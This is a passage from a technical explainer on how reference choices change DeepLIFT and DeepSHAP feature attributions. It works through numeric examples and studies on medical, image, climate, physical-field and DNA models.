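|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
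| (5, 5) | (0, −3) | (−1, −2) |
| Average over both | (0, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

Both sets of Rescale scores are off by 1 per feature, but the errors happen to cancel exactly when averaged. If three quarters of the population were at (0, 0), the averaged scores would be (0, 0.75) instead of the exact (0.5, 0.25).

In the exact column, feature $i_1$ gets an average credit of zero because it raises the output by 1 compared with half of the population and lowers it by 1 compared with the other half. A feature that the model ignores would also get zero, so the average alone can't distinguish the two cases. The spread of the scores for individual references can, and checking it takes little extra work because DeepSHAP already computes those scores.

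### Conditional and interventional expectations

The gap between Lundberg and Lee's first two lines matters when features are correlated. Suppose two thermometers record whether a patient has a fever (1) or not (0), they always give the same reading, and half of all patients have a fever. A model returns the first reading, $f = t_1$, and ignores the second. The average output is 0.5 and the output for a patient with a fever is 1, so the attributions for that patient must explain a difference of 0.5.

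The *conditional expectation*, which Chen and colleagues call observational, is the output we expect once we know a reading. If we know that $t_2 = 1$, we also know that $t_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1 whichever reading we learn first, and each thermometer gets an attribution of 0.25. The *interventional expectation* sets $t_2$ to 1 and draws $t_1$ from the population as if the two were unrelated. Setting $t_2$ doesn't change the expected output, so $t_1$ gets 0.5 and $t_2$ gets 0.

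The conditional version describes what we can infer about the prediction from a feature's value, while the interventional version describes how the model uses that value. Chen and colleagues say both have trade-offs. They chose the interventional version because it is closest to DeepSHAP and doesn't require estimating the joint distribution of all the features, which is hard.

Its drawback is that it breaks up combinations that always occur together. Mixing a feverish patient with a healthy reference produces readings of 1 and 0, a pair no patient has, and the exact credits depend on the model's output for such pairs. For any patient who can exist, the three models below all return the same output. The background set is the whole population, and the patient being explained has a fever.

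| Model | Conditional credits | Exact interventional credits | DeepSHAP (Rescale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| $t_1 + 100\,(t_1 - t_2)$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (50.5, −50) | (50.5, −50) |
| $t_1 + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t_1 - t_2 - 0.5)$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (13, −12.5) | (0.5, 0) |

DeepSHAP runs only real patients through the network here, not mixtures. This can protect it from the problem, as it does in the third model. The ReLU there is off for every real patient, so its slope is zero and the strange behaviour at (1, 0) doesn't affect the scores. RevealCancel would bring that behaviour back into the scores and return (13, −12.5), because it tests the positive and negative contributions to a unit separately.

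In the second model, unrealistic inputs still influence DeepSHAP's attributions, even though DeepSHAP never runs them. The weights 101 and −100 cancel for every real patient, but the backward pass multiplies by each weight separately. In the third model, DeepSHAP does ignore unrealistic inputs, and its attributions differ from the interventional Shapley values it is meant to estimate by 12.5 per feature. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the goal is to estimate those values or to explain the model's behaviour on real patients.

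Chen and colleagues suggest that a background set of people similar to the person whose prediction is being explained could produce fewer unrealistic mixtures of features. For example, one old man's age and another's blood pressure could plausibly belong to the same patient. Chen and colleagues don't measure this effect.

### How many references are enough

For a fixed background set, DeepSHAP returns the same scores every time. Chen and colleagues list this as an advantage over KernelSHAP and similar methods, which can treat any model as a black box but usually sample combinations of features at random. DeepSHAP's scores vary only if someone draws a new background set (or retrains the network). If the scores for feature $i$ against single references have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ across the population, then the average over $B$ independent draws has a standard deviation of

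$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{B}}.$$

Ten times as many references therefore reduce the noise only by a factor of about three. In the minimum network, for example, if half of the population is at (0, 4) and half at (4, 0), DeepSHAP over the whole population ranks $i_1$ (1.2) above $i_2$ (0.8). A random sample of ten references reverses that ranking about 38% of the time, and a sample of a hundred reverses it about 4% of the time.

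Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured this noise on a network with two hidden ReLU layers, trained to predict death from 21 variables such as age, heart rate and platelet count. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and covered 44,918 admissions, of which 3,958 ended in death. They tested background sets ranging from 100 references (the number SHAP's documentation suggests) to 1,000. At each size, they drew 100 random sets and used SHAP's DeepExplainer to explain the same 13,476 admissions with each set.

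To compare the resulting rankings of the variables, they split each ranking into quarters and used two measures:

- The *Jaccard index* compares which variables fall in each quarter and ignores their order.
- An adapted *BLEU score*, a measure from machine translation, counts how many pairs of neighbours in a quarter are the same in both rankings.

If two rankings of twelve variables differ only by one swap of neighbours in the first quarter and one in the third, the Jaccard index is a perfect 1 and the BLEU score is 0.5. (Yuan and colleagues use this example but print 0.25, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

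| Background size | Variance of the scores for age, summed over admissions | Mean BLEU score | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.3 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

When the number of references increased from 100 to 1,000, the variance fell by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. The formula predicts a factor of 10. Variables mostly stayed in the same quarter of the ranking even with 100 references, but their exact order still varied with 1,000.

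A ranking based on 13,476 admissions still fluctuates because every admission shares the same background set. If the set happens to contain too many old patients, the age scores of all the admissions shift together, and explaining more admissions doesn't average the shift away.

Yuan and colleagues also found the top and bottom quarters more stable than the middle two, and concluded that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably. Part of this pattern follows from the measure, because a variable can leave the top quarter only by moving down, while one in the second quarter can leave in either direction.

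Some of the variances look too large to come from sampling exact Shapley values. Yuan and colleagues define the explained output as a probability, and an exact Shapley value for a probability lies between −1 and 1. An average over 100 independent references then has a variance of at most 0.01 per admission, or about 135 summed over all admissions. This limit wouldn't apply if the program in fact explained the logit. Five variables exceed the limit, with platelet count highest at 325. One likely cause is approximation error, because Rescale scores can go well outside the range from −1 to 1 when large contributions cancel, and they can change a lot from one reference to the next. Approximation error may therefore add noise as well as shift the average, in which case a user needs more references than exact values would require.

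Yuan and colleagues advise using as many references as computing time allows, up to the whole training set. They suggest timing a trial run with 100 first, because running time grows in proportion to the number of references. They tested only one network on one dataset, so the sizes in the table don't show how many references another model needs.

### Who is in the background set

A random sample of intensive-care patients contains mostly survivors. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, argue that this imbalance distorts explanations for the patients who died. They also used MIMIC-III and 21 variables, with a somewhat deeper network, and compared a background set with the original death rate of 8.8% to one with 50% deaths. They then balanced the explained patients in the same way, keeping all the deaths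 and only some of the survivors.

In their first test, Liu and colleagues plotted every patient's scores for each variable and marked 14 points that broke the general trend, such as one that went against the tendency for old age to raise the predicted risk. With the balanced background set, 11 of the 14 followed the trend. Balancing the explained patients corrected two more. The last point, from a patient with a very high chloride level, still broke the trend, and they regard it as a genuine outlier.

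For their second test, they ranked the variables by average absolute score and trained new networks on only the top few. They then measured each network's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

| Variables used | AUC, original sets | AUC, both sets balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| Top 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
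| Top 8 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| Top 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| Top 20 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The gains are small and practically disappear from the top 12 variables onward, where the two rankings select nearly the same variables. The largest gain, 0.014, is about half the width of the 95% confidence interval for the full model's AUC, which runs from 0.814 to 0.841. The test also measures how useful the variables are to a new network rather than whether the scores describe the old one.

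Liu and colleagues call the odd points inaccurate SHAP values, but changing the death rate mainly changes the question. With a share $p$ of deaths in the background set, the DeepSHAP score is

$$\phi_i = p\,\phi_i^{\text{died}} + (1 - p)\,\phi_i^{\text{survived}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the average scores against references who died and references who survived. Balancing raises $p$ from 0.088 to 0.5. In the minimum network, let (0, 4) stand for the survivors and (4, 0) for the deaths. The exact credits for the input (3, 2) are then (2.28, −0.28) with 8.8% deaths and (1.25, 0.75) with 50%. The second feature's credit changes sign, and both answers are correct. One compares the patient with a typical admission, the other with an artificial population in which half of the patients died.

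The odd points could still have been partly noise, because Liu and colleagues appear to have drawn only one background set for each death rate. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that redrawing the set at the same 8.8% death rate would also have moved some points. Comparing a few such draws would have separated the effect of random sampling from that of the death rate. A user who cares about both groups could report the scores against survivors and against deaths separately instead of choosing $p$, which needs no more computation than one balanced set of the same total size.

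### Scores that change between runs

The most thorough recent experiments on unstable SHAP scores don't cover DeepSHAP. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, which need only a model's outputs. They explained five types of model on four tabular datasets, five times each, with a new background set of 100 rows for every run.

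The changes looked negligible when measured by the overall distance between two sets of scores, but they could still alter the feature rankings. For a transformer that predicts missed loan payments, the top-ranked feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable than those of uncertain ones, and for several models on the loan data they were less stable.

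These figures don't measure DeepSHAP directly, but part of the cause probably applies to it too. The loan data has ten features, few enough for Kernel SHAP to try all 1,024 combinations, so the random background sets are the obvious source of the variation, though Hwang and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the source. DeepSHAP with 100 random rows would have the same sampling problem. How much its scores would vary is unknown, because the Rescale rule could make them more or less sensitive to the reference than exact Shapley values are.

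They also tried replacing the random rows with 100 cluster centres, a common way to shrink a background set. The scores became much more stable from run to run but often moved away from those computed with the full training data. On the loan data, 78% to 90% of comparisons with the full-data scores exceeded their threshold for disagreement about the top three features. Mismatched model outputs between the runs may explain part of that gap for some of the neural networks. The decision tree had no such mismatch, and its figure was 89%, against 6% with random rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that cluster centres define a different background distribution, so the scores estimate a different quantity.

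A study that used DeepSHAP shows how hard these effects can be to separate in practice. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained networks to detect depression from the brain recordings of 140 people. They explained 4,000 two-second segments with Captum's version of DeepSHAP, using 40 random training segments as the background set for each of five networks. DeepSHAP's ranking of the electrodes agreed only weakly with those of four other methods (rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.44), while integrated gradients agreed closely with two of the others (0.89 and 0.93).

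Šarčević and Frid attribute the difference to the methods' underlying assumptions, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Integrated gradients compared each segment with a flat zero signal or random noise, whereas DeepSHAP compared it with real recordings, so the attributions were relative to different references. Using 40 references also leaves about 1.6 times as much sampling noise as using 100 would. Explaining 4,000 segments doesn't reduce this noise, because all the segments for one network share the same 40 references. Approximation error may have contributed too. Šarčević and Frid varied the reference only for integrated gradients. They could have measured the sampling noise by repeating DeepSHAP with a second set of 40 segments, and removed the difference in references by running integrated gradients against the same real segments.

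## What changing the reference did in images, health records and scientific data

The effect of a reference is clearest when only the reference changes and the network, the method and the explained input stay fixed. Several studies have made this comparison with DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP or a related method. None of the DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP comparisons below included exact Shapley values, so it takes some arithmetic to tell whether the scores changed because the new reference changed what they measure or because of approximation error.

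### Dark pixels under a black reference

Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and it classified 75.56% of the test images correctly. They explained photographs using DeepLIFT with an all-black reference, then using DeepSHAP with 1,000 random training images as references. For each pixel, they added up the absolute scores of the three colour channels, then compared how pixels and credit were distributed across brightness levels. Dark pixels were common but got little credit with the black reference, whereas they got a large share with the training images.

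Chen and colleagues call the first result a bias, but it seems to come mostly from changing what each pixel is compared with. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.05 differs from black by 0.05 and from a training image with 0.5 in the same place by 0.45. With similar multipliers, its score against the training image would be about nine times as large in magnitude. With a black reference, the exact Shapley value of an exactly black pixel is also zero.

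In a 2021 replication, Chen and colleagues found the same loss of credit with integrated gradients and with IME, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling and doesn't use DeepLIFT's slopes. This supports the reading above, because it makes approximation error in DeepLIFT unlikely to be the main cause.

Averaging over training images moves the blind spot from black to a medium grey and limits it to the linear part of the network's response. To the extent that the network responds linearly, a pixel of average brightness still gets an average score of zero.

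Chen and colleagues also claim that the new scores are more sensible, which is harder to confirm. They judged this by eye, from dark regions that look important to a person. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), which studies integrated gradients rather than DeepLIFT, shows how such judgements can go wrong. It uses a version of MNIST in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit, from 0 for a zero to 255 for a nine. A network with over 99% accuracy relied heavily on the corner. Yet a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced the picture that better matched what people expect.

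In that dataset the corner of every zero is completely black, so integrated gradients and DeepLIFT would both assign it zero attribution with a black reference, even though its blackness identifies the digit.

The same article used Inception V4, a network with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet, to show that the blind spot follows whatever constant colour one picks as the reference. This finding carries over to DeepLIFT. The alternatives have problems of their own:

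| Reference image | Problem |
|---|---|
| Every pixel moved as far as possible from its actual value | contains a lot of information about the original image |
| Blurred copy of the image | favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Random noise | can match some pixels by chance |
| Many training images, averaged | needs more samples before the scores settle |

The article compared the references by replacing the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 correctly classified images with average or blurred values and measuring how far the correct class's logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other references. A blurred reference did as well as those two when the test also blurred the pixels, which illustrates the objection that masking tests favour a reference that matches the mask. When the test instead replaced a box around the heat map's centre of mass,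 all the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. The article doesn't name a best reference, and its rankings are for integrated gradients, so they don't show which reference to use with DeepLIFT.

### One man compared with two populations

The health example from Chen and colleagues is easier to interpret because each of its two comparisons corresponds to a question someone might ask. In 2021, they trained a network on NHANES I, a US health survey, to predict death within fifteen years, and it reached an AUC of 0.872. They used DeepSHAP to explain the prediction for a 74-year-old man, first with a background set drawn from the whole survey and then with one of older men.

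When an active older man was compared with the general population, which includes many women and younger people, his age and sex received much of the credit. Changing the reference to older men reduced the credit for age and removed it for sex. Physical activity became much more important because older people are less active than the general population, so his activity set him further apart from them.

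A linear model with invented numbers reproduces all three changes. In this model, the log-odds of death rise by 0.08 for each year of age and by 0.5 for men, and fall by 0.6 for active people.

| Feature | The man | Average, everyone | Credit | Average, older men | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 74 | 50 | +1.92 | 68 | +0.48 |
| Male | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Active | 1 | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.3 | −0.42 |
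| Total | | | +1.93 | | +0.06 |

A linear model has no approximation error, and the averages here are exact, so every change in this table comes from comparing the man with different references. The same is true for sex in the real network, because the man has the same value as every reference. For age and activity, the new references also changed the slopes inside the network. Both attributions moved in the direction the new comparison would produce, but the size of the changes could include some approximation error.

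In their 2019 version of the example, Chen and colleagues used a network with 82.56% accuracy to predict the risk of a 67-year-old man. Age and sex again lost their importance when they compared him with men over 60, and they comment that he may not have cause for concern. But his predicted risk is the same in both explanations. The small scores in the comparison with men over 60 mean that his risk is close to that group's average, which may be high. In the linear example, the total of the scores falls from 1.93 to 0.06 while the man's log-odds do not change.

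### Choosing the population by clustering

Picking "older men" by hand leaves a lot to the user. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest *k-means clustering*, which divides people into $k$ groups. The algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They set $k$ to 8 and clustered by age and sex. One of the groups consisted of men aged 62 to 75, and its members became the background set for explaining men in that group. (Unlike the cluster centres that Hwang and colleagues tested, these references are real people.)

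One recommendation is to cluster people on meaningful features that they can't change, such as age. The members of a cluster then differ little in those features, so most of the credit goes to other features. This is useful to a doctor advising a patient, because the patient can't lower their risk by changing their age.

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of reference by replacing features with their averages among older men, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measuring the effect on the prediction. Scores computed against the cluster of older men did substantially better than scores computed against the general population. The test takes its averages from the same men who served as references, so it mainly confirms that the scores explain predictions relative to older men.

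The clusters depend on how the features are scaled. If sex is coded as 0 or 1 and age is in years, two people can differ by 1 in sex and by 50 in age, so age would almost entirely determine the clusters. Since Chen and colleagues found a cluster of only men, they presumably rescaled the features.

Sharp boundaries between groups also make the scores jump. A man of 62 who is among the youngest in his group gets a negative score for age, while a man of 61 who is among the oldest in the next younger group gets a positive one. Both scores can be exactly right, because the two men are compared with different people, but someone who plots all patients' scores together could mistake the jump for an effect of turning 62. Using the patients nearest in age as each person's background set would avoid the jump, but then every patient would be compared with a different set of people.

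### A synthetic problem with a known answer

With real patients, nobody knows the correct importance of each feature. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, built a dataset where they did know. It has two features, $A$ and $B$, and two groups of equal size:

- In the low group, both features lie between 0 and 2. A case belongs to class 2 if $A$ is above 1, and $B$ is irrelevant.
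- In the high group, both features lie between 3 and 5. A case belongs to class 2 if $B$ is above 4, and $A$ is irrelevant.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network with four hidden ReLUs, which reached 99% accuracy. Their method for summarising explanations takes the absolute scores for each case, scales them to add up to one, and groups cases with similar rankings of the features. Ideally, it would split the 2,000 test cases into two groups of 1,000, one dominated by $A$ and the other by $B$. With scores from LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, it produced groups of 953 and 1,047. With DeepLIFT, the importances and the groups "varied greatly" with the reference. They give no figures for DeepLIFT and see no natural choice of reference for these data.

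This sounds like a failure of DeepLIFT, but the same thing can happen without any error. The following logit classifies every case correctly, also with four ReLUs:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(A) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A - 2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A - 3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(B - 3) - 1.$$

The logit equals $A - 1$ in the low group and $B - 4$ in the high group. Each ReLU depends on only one feature, so the Rescale scores equal the exact Shapley values for every reference. The table gives the scores for $A$ and $B$ in two cases, both with a logit of 0.8.

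| Reference | Logit at reference | Case (1.8, 1), where only $A$ matters | Case (4, 4.8), where only $B$ matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | (1.8, 0) | (0, 1.8) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0.8, 0) | (−1, 1.8) |
| (4, 4) | 0 | (1.8, −1) | (0, 0.8) |
| (2, 5) | 3 | (−0.2, −2) | (−2, −0.2) |
| Average over both groups | – | (1.3, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.3) |
| Average over the case's own group | – | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) |

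The reference (2, 5) reverses the importance of the two features in both cases. It combines a value of $A$ from the low group with a value of $B$ from the high group, a combination found in no real case. The reference (0, 0) credits the right feature in each case, but only because of how this network behaves.

Choosing a reference with a neutral output doesn't solve the problem. The references (1, 1) and (4, 4) both have a logit of 0, and each assigns credit to an irrelevant feature in the other group. With (4, 4), $B$ outranks $A$ in every low-group case where $A$ is below 1, so $B$ would rank first in about 1,500 of the 2,000 cases.

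Ibrahim and colleagues got a similarly lopsided result with integrated gradients. They searched for a reference with a neutral prediction and found groups of 610 cases for $A$ and 1,390 for $B$. Their network may have worked differently from the formula above, but it could have produced such a split without any approximation error.

In the last row of the table, each case is compared only with its own group, just as older men are compared with other older men, and the irrelevant feature gets zero attribution both times. This works here because the two groups follow different rules and we know which group each case belongs to.

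Ibrahim and colleagues also report a case where the reference mattered little. They trained a network with two hidden layers to recognise poisonous mushrooms from 23 categorical features, with about 99% accuracy. Changing the reference only slightly altered the weights and ranks of the top features for 1,000 mushrooms. Under the reference they chose, for which the network's prediction was nearly even between poisonous and edible, odour, habitat and spore-print colour stood out in every group of explanations. The reference may have mattered little because a few strong features dominate whichever one is used. Their method also ignores the signs of the scores, so it would miss a score changing from positive to negative.

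### Why methods disagree about the top feature

The ranking of features within a single case is especially sensitive to the reference. In Koenen and Wright's simulated data, two features with averages of 0 and 2 each add their own value to the outcome. For a case with values of 0.5 and 2.1, an all-zeros reference gives credits of 0.5 and 2.1, which ranks the second feature higher. Using the average case as the reference gives credits of 0.5 and 0.1, which ranks the first feature higher, and both rankings are correct for the reference used.

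Koenen and Wright argue that this explains most of the *disagreement problem*, the finding that popular attribution methods often name different features as the most important. They reproduced the problem on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The methods ranked features differently within individual cases, but each feature's scores across all cases were highly correlated between most methods. The exceptions were the methods that use only the gradient. Different references would produce this pattern, because they can shift all of a feature's scores by the same amount.

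They then ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. Each network learned from 12 features whose separate effects add up, and they repeated each setting 200 times. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its scores and its true effects across 1,000 test cases.

This measure has a useful property. If the effects are additive and $g_i$ is the effect of feature $i$, the exact score is

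$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i).$$

A new reference changes only the second term, which is the same for every case, so the correlation stays the same. If the correlation falls anyway, the new comparison can't be the cause.

It did fall with a zero reference when the features were unscaled, or scaled only by their largest absolute value, and it fell further as the effects became more complex. Using the average case as the reference largely fixed this. Koenen and Wright suspect that the approximations got worse because zero was no longer a neutral value for such data. The trained networks may also not have been quite additive near zero, where they may have had few examples to learn from. In that case, the exact Shapley values would have got worse too. This could be checked by computing those values, which takes only 4,096 runs per case with 12 features.

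By this measure, a single average reference did about as well as DeepSHAP's average over many references. In a second test, Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome, and checked how many of those 10 were among the 10 highest absolute scores in each case. The methods with a single average reference did significantly worse than those that average over many references. Of the latter, DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule was the most reliable.

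A squared effect is one way this can happen. If a feature follows a standard normal distribution and adds $x^2$ to the outcome, its score is $x^2$ with the average reference and $x^2 - 1$ when averaging over the population. The first score is within 0.1 of zero in about 25% of cases, the second in only about 5%. An important feature therefore drops to the bottom of the ranking more often with the average reference. Both scores are exact for an additive model, so they again differ because they measure different things.

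Koenen and Wright conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Their simulations support this for additive effects and uncorrelated features. The simulations didn't include interactions between features, where cancellation and chaining cause DeepLIFT's largest errors, so the conclusion may not hold for networks that depend on interactions.

### One warm year and four comparisons

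The references have an obvious meaning for one real network from climate science. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, used 80 simulations from one climate model, covering 1850 to 2100. Their network takes a 10,512-pixel map of one simulation's average temperatures for a year and predicts that year's global average temperature, averaged across all the simulations. To do this well, it has to pick out the warming due to outside causes such as greenhouse gases and ignore natural fluctuations such as El Niño. It has two hidden layers, with eight and five ReLUs, and a typical error of 0.068°C.

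They used both integrated gradients and DeepSHAP to explain the prediction of 15.4°C for one simulated map of 2022. Each reference was a single map, so there was no sampling noise.

| Reference | Output at reference | Difference to explain | Regions with the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | tropics to mid-latitudes, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
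| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the changes as answers to different scientific questions, and the formulas support this interpretation. Each pixel's difference-from-reference is its local warming with the 1850–1880 reference and its local temperature with the all-zeros reference. If the maps are in degrees Celsius, as the output near 0°C suggests, a cold mountain region with an average temperature close to freezing differs little from the all-zeros reference, just as dark pixels differ little from a black one. That probably explains why the Himalayas matter so much in the historical comparison and so little in the one with zero.

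The scores depend on more than the temperature differences, though. The polar regions warmed strongly after 1850–1880 but received almost no attribution, perhaps because their temperatures vary too much from year to year to be a reliable sign of global warming. The strong El Niño pattern in the Pacific in 2025 received no attribution either.

For each reference, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps. Mamalakis and colleagues think this is because the network is small and the task nearly linear. In a fully linear network, both methods would also give the exact Shapley values, so approximation error was probably small here. The agreement alone doesn't prove this, since two methods can share an error, as they did in Captum's example.

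They also warn that comparing two methods with different references creates disagreement unrelated to the methods themselves, which may also affect Šarčević and Frid's results. Some methods have a fixed reference that users may not notice. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that gradient times input always uses zero as its reference, which represents the normal climate if the inputs are standardised deviations from it.

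They suggest, less convincingly, that a classifier needs only one reference, an input without information, because the classes already provide the comparison. But the mortality model is a classifier, and comparing a patient with everyone and comparing the same patient with older men answer different, useful questions. In the synthetic problem, several references give a perfectly neutral output but produce different attribution scores.

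### When zero is a physical state

A zero reference can also change how the system behaves. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) studied networks that take a physical field as input, such as the temperature at every point of a plate, and predict another field. They trained a second network to estimate Shapley values for regions of the input. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP would face the same choice of reference, although this method is neither of them.

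In a heat problem, zero means no heat. In a model of fluid flowing through porous ground, the input is the permeability of each cell, so setting a cell to zero blocks all flow through it rather than removing information about it.

Stiller and colleagues compared a zero reference with the average value of each input field, for the flow problem and for a model of a substance that spreads through soil and partly sticks to it. They divided each field into 1,024 cells and explained 30 test inputs at three points each. The correlations below are between the Shapley values for the two references, with each set estimated from 300,000 runs. The fit measures how well OperatorSHAP's scores predict the output when random groups of cells are set to the reference (1 is perfect).

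| Problem | Median correlation between the two references | Fit, zero reference | Fit, average reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through porous ground | −0.24 | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Spreading and sticking in soil | −0.02 | 0.994 | 0.915 |

The two references give essentially unrelated maps, and both maps fit well. In one example of the flow problem, the zero reference gave most of the credit to the cells around the explained point, because walls there would cut off the flow. The average reference always let fluid through, and it spread credit to cells across the whole field.

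These low correlations come from the change in what the output is being compared with, and from the network's response to fields unlike those it was trained on. Stiller and colleagues note that a zero reference can be physically implausible in this way. Noise in the estimates can't explain the correlations, because integrated gradients, computed separately, had a median correlation of at least 0.95 with the estimated Shapley values for both references in both problems. Nor can OperatorSHAP's approximation error, because the comparison between references doesn't use its scores.

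The choice of reference matters much less for fields whose average is close to zero, as in Stiller and colleagues' heat problems, because the zero and average references are almost the same. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT would run the flow network on completely impermeable ground and use the result to set the slope of every nonlinear unit. An unrealistic reference could therefore affect DeepLIFT's approximation error as well as the comparison it makes, but their experiment doesn't test this.

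## References for DNA sequence models

Genomics was one of the first uses of DeepLIFT, and Shrikumar and colleagues applied the 2016 version to DNA models. A typical model takes a stretch of DNA, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and predicts whether a certain protein binds there or how accessible the DNA is in a certain type of cell. Biologists want to know which letters the prediction depends on, because those letters often form a *motif*, a short sequence that a regulatory protein recognises. The reference can be a black picture for an image model or an average year for a model of temperature maps, but DNA has no obvious neutral input, because every position in a real sequence holds one of four letters and none of them means "nothing here".

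### Four numbers for each letter

The usual *one-hot coding* turns each letter into four numbers: A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), G becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and T becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). Numbering the letters from 1 to 4 would wrongly imply that A is closer to C than to T. For example, in *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019) fed their network 145-letter sequences as tables with 145 rows and 4 columns. DeepLIFT scores all four input features at each position, and the sum of these scores is the position's credit.

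Suppose a position holds an A, and the model simply adds a weight of 1.0 for A, 0.2 for C, 0 for G or −0.4 for T. If the reference has the values $r_A$, $r_C$, $r_G$ and $r_T$ there, the credit is

$$C = 1.0 - (1.0\,r_A + 0.2\,r_C + 0\,r_G - 0.4\,r_T).$$

| Reference at this position | Values for A, C, G, T | Credit | Possible in a real sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | no |
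| Expected letter frequencies | (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.78 | no |
| Letter A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |
| Letter C | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | yes |
| Letter G | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | yes |
| Letter T | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.4 | yes |

The model is linear, so every credit is exact and the rows differ only in what they compare the A with. When the reference is the base frequencies, 0.12 of the 0.78 comes from the feature for T, although the sequence has no T at this position. The feature gets positive credit because T lowers the output and its value is 0.3 in the reference but 0 in the sequence.

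Because the model is linear, 0.78 is also the average credit against random sequences with these letter frequencies. With 20 random sequences, sampling noise would typically shift the average for this position by about 0.12.

### What is wrong with zeros

*Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* (2020) argues that a reference should ideally contain no features, and likens an all-zero sequence to a black image. The comparison is only partly right, since an all-zero sequence, unlike a black image, does not represent a possible example of its kind, because a row of four zeros does not encode any DNA base.

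The four numbers at a position always add up to 1, so we can add 0.5 to all four weights and lower the model's bias by 0.5 without changing its output for any DNA sequence. The weights are now 1.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The credit against zeros rises from 1.0 to 1.5, while the credits against the frequencies and against C stay at 0.78 and 0.8. Because the outputs are identical, we can't use DNA data to determine whether 1.0 or 1.5 is the right credit.

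*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic et al., 2023) traces noise in gradients to the same freedom. One-hot letters lie on a *simplex*, here the set of non-negative values that add up to 1. A network can behave arbitrarily off the simplex and still predict well, since no data lie there. Its gradient can therefore have a random component that points off the simplex, which adds noise to the explanation. Subtracting the average of the four gradients at a position from each of them removes this component. In the example, the gradient for A becomes 0.8 with either set of weights, which is also the DeepLIFT credit against a reference of 0.25 for every letter.

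Majdandzic and colleagues' argument is about gradients, but the algebra also shows when DeepLIFT avoids the problem. If the reference's four values at a position add up to 1, the four differences-from-reference add up to 0, so anything common to all four multipliers cancels in the position's credit. References made of frequencies or real letters meet this condition, but an all-zeros reference does not. In a network with ReLUs, zeros can also distort the slopes, because each first-layer unit's reference pre-activation is then just its bias, which contains the arbitrary constant.

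### Fractions of a letter

The frequency reference stays on the simplex, but no sequence has 0.3 of an A. This starts to matter once the model is nonlinear. Take a unit that detects the word GA:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + a_2 - 1),$$

where $g_1$ is the G value at the first position and $a_2$ is the A value at the second. The unit outputs 1 for GA and 0 for every other pair of letters. The table explains its output for GA.

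| Reference | Difference to explain | Rescale credits (G, A) | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Expected letter frequencies | 1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Random sequences, averaged | 0.94 | (0.52, 0.42) | (0.52, 0.42) |

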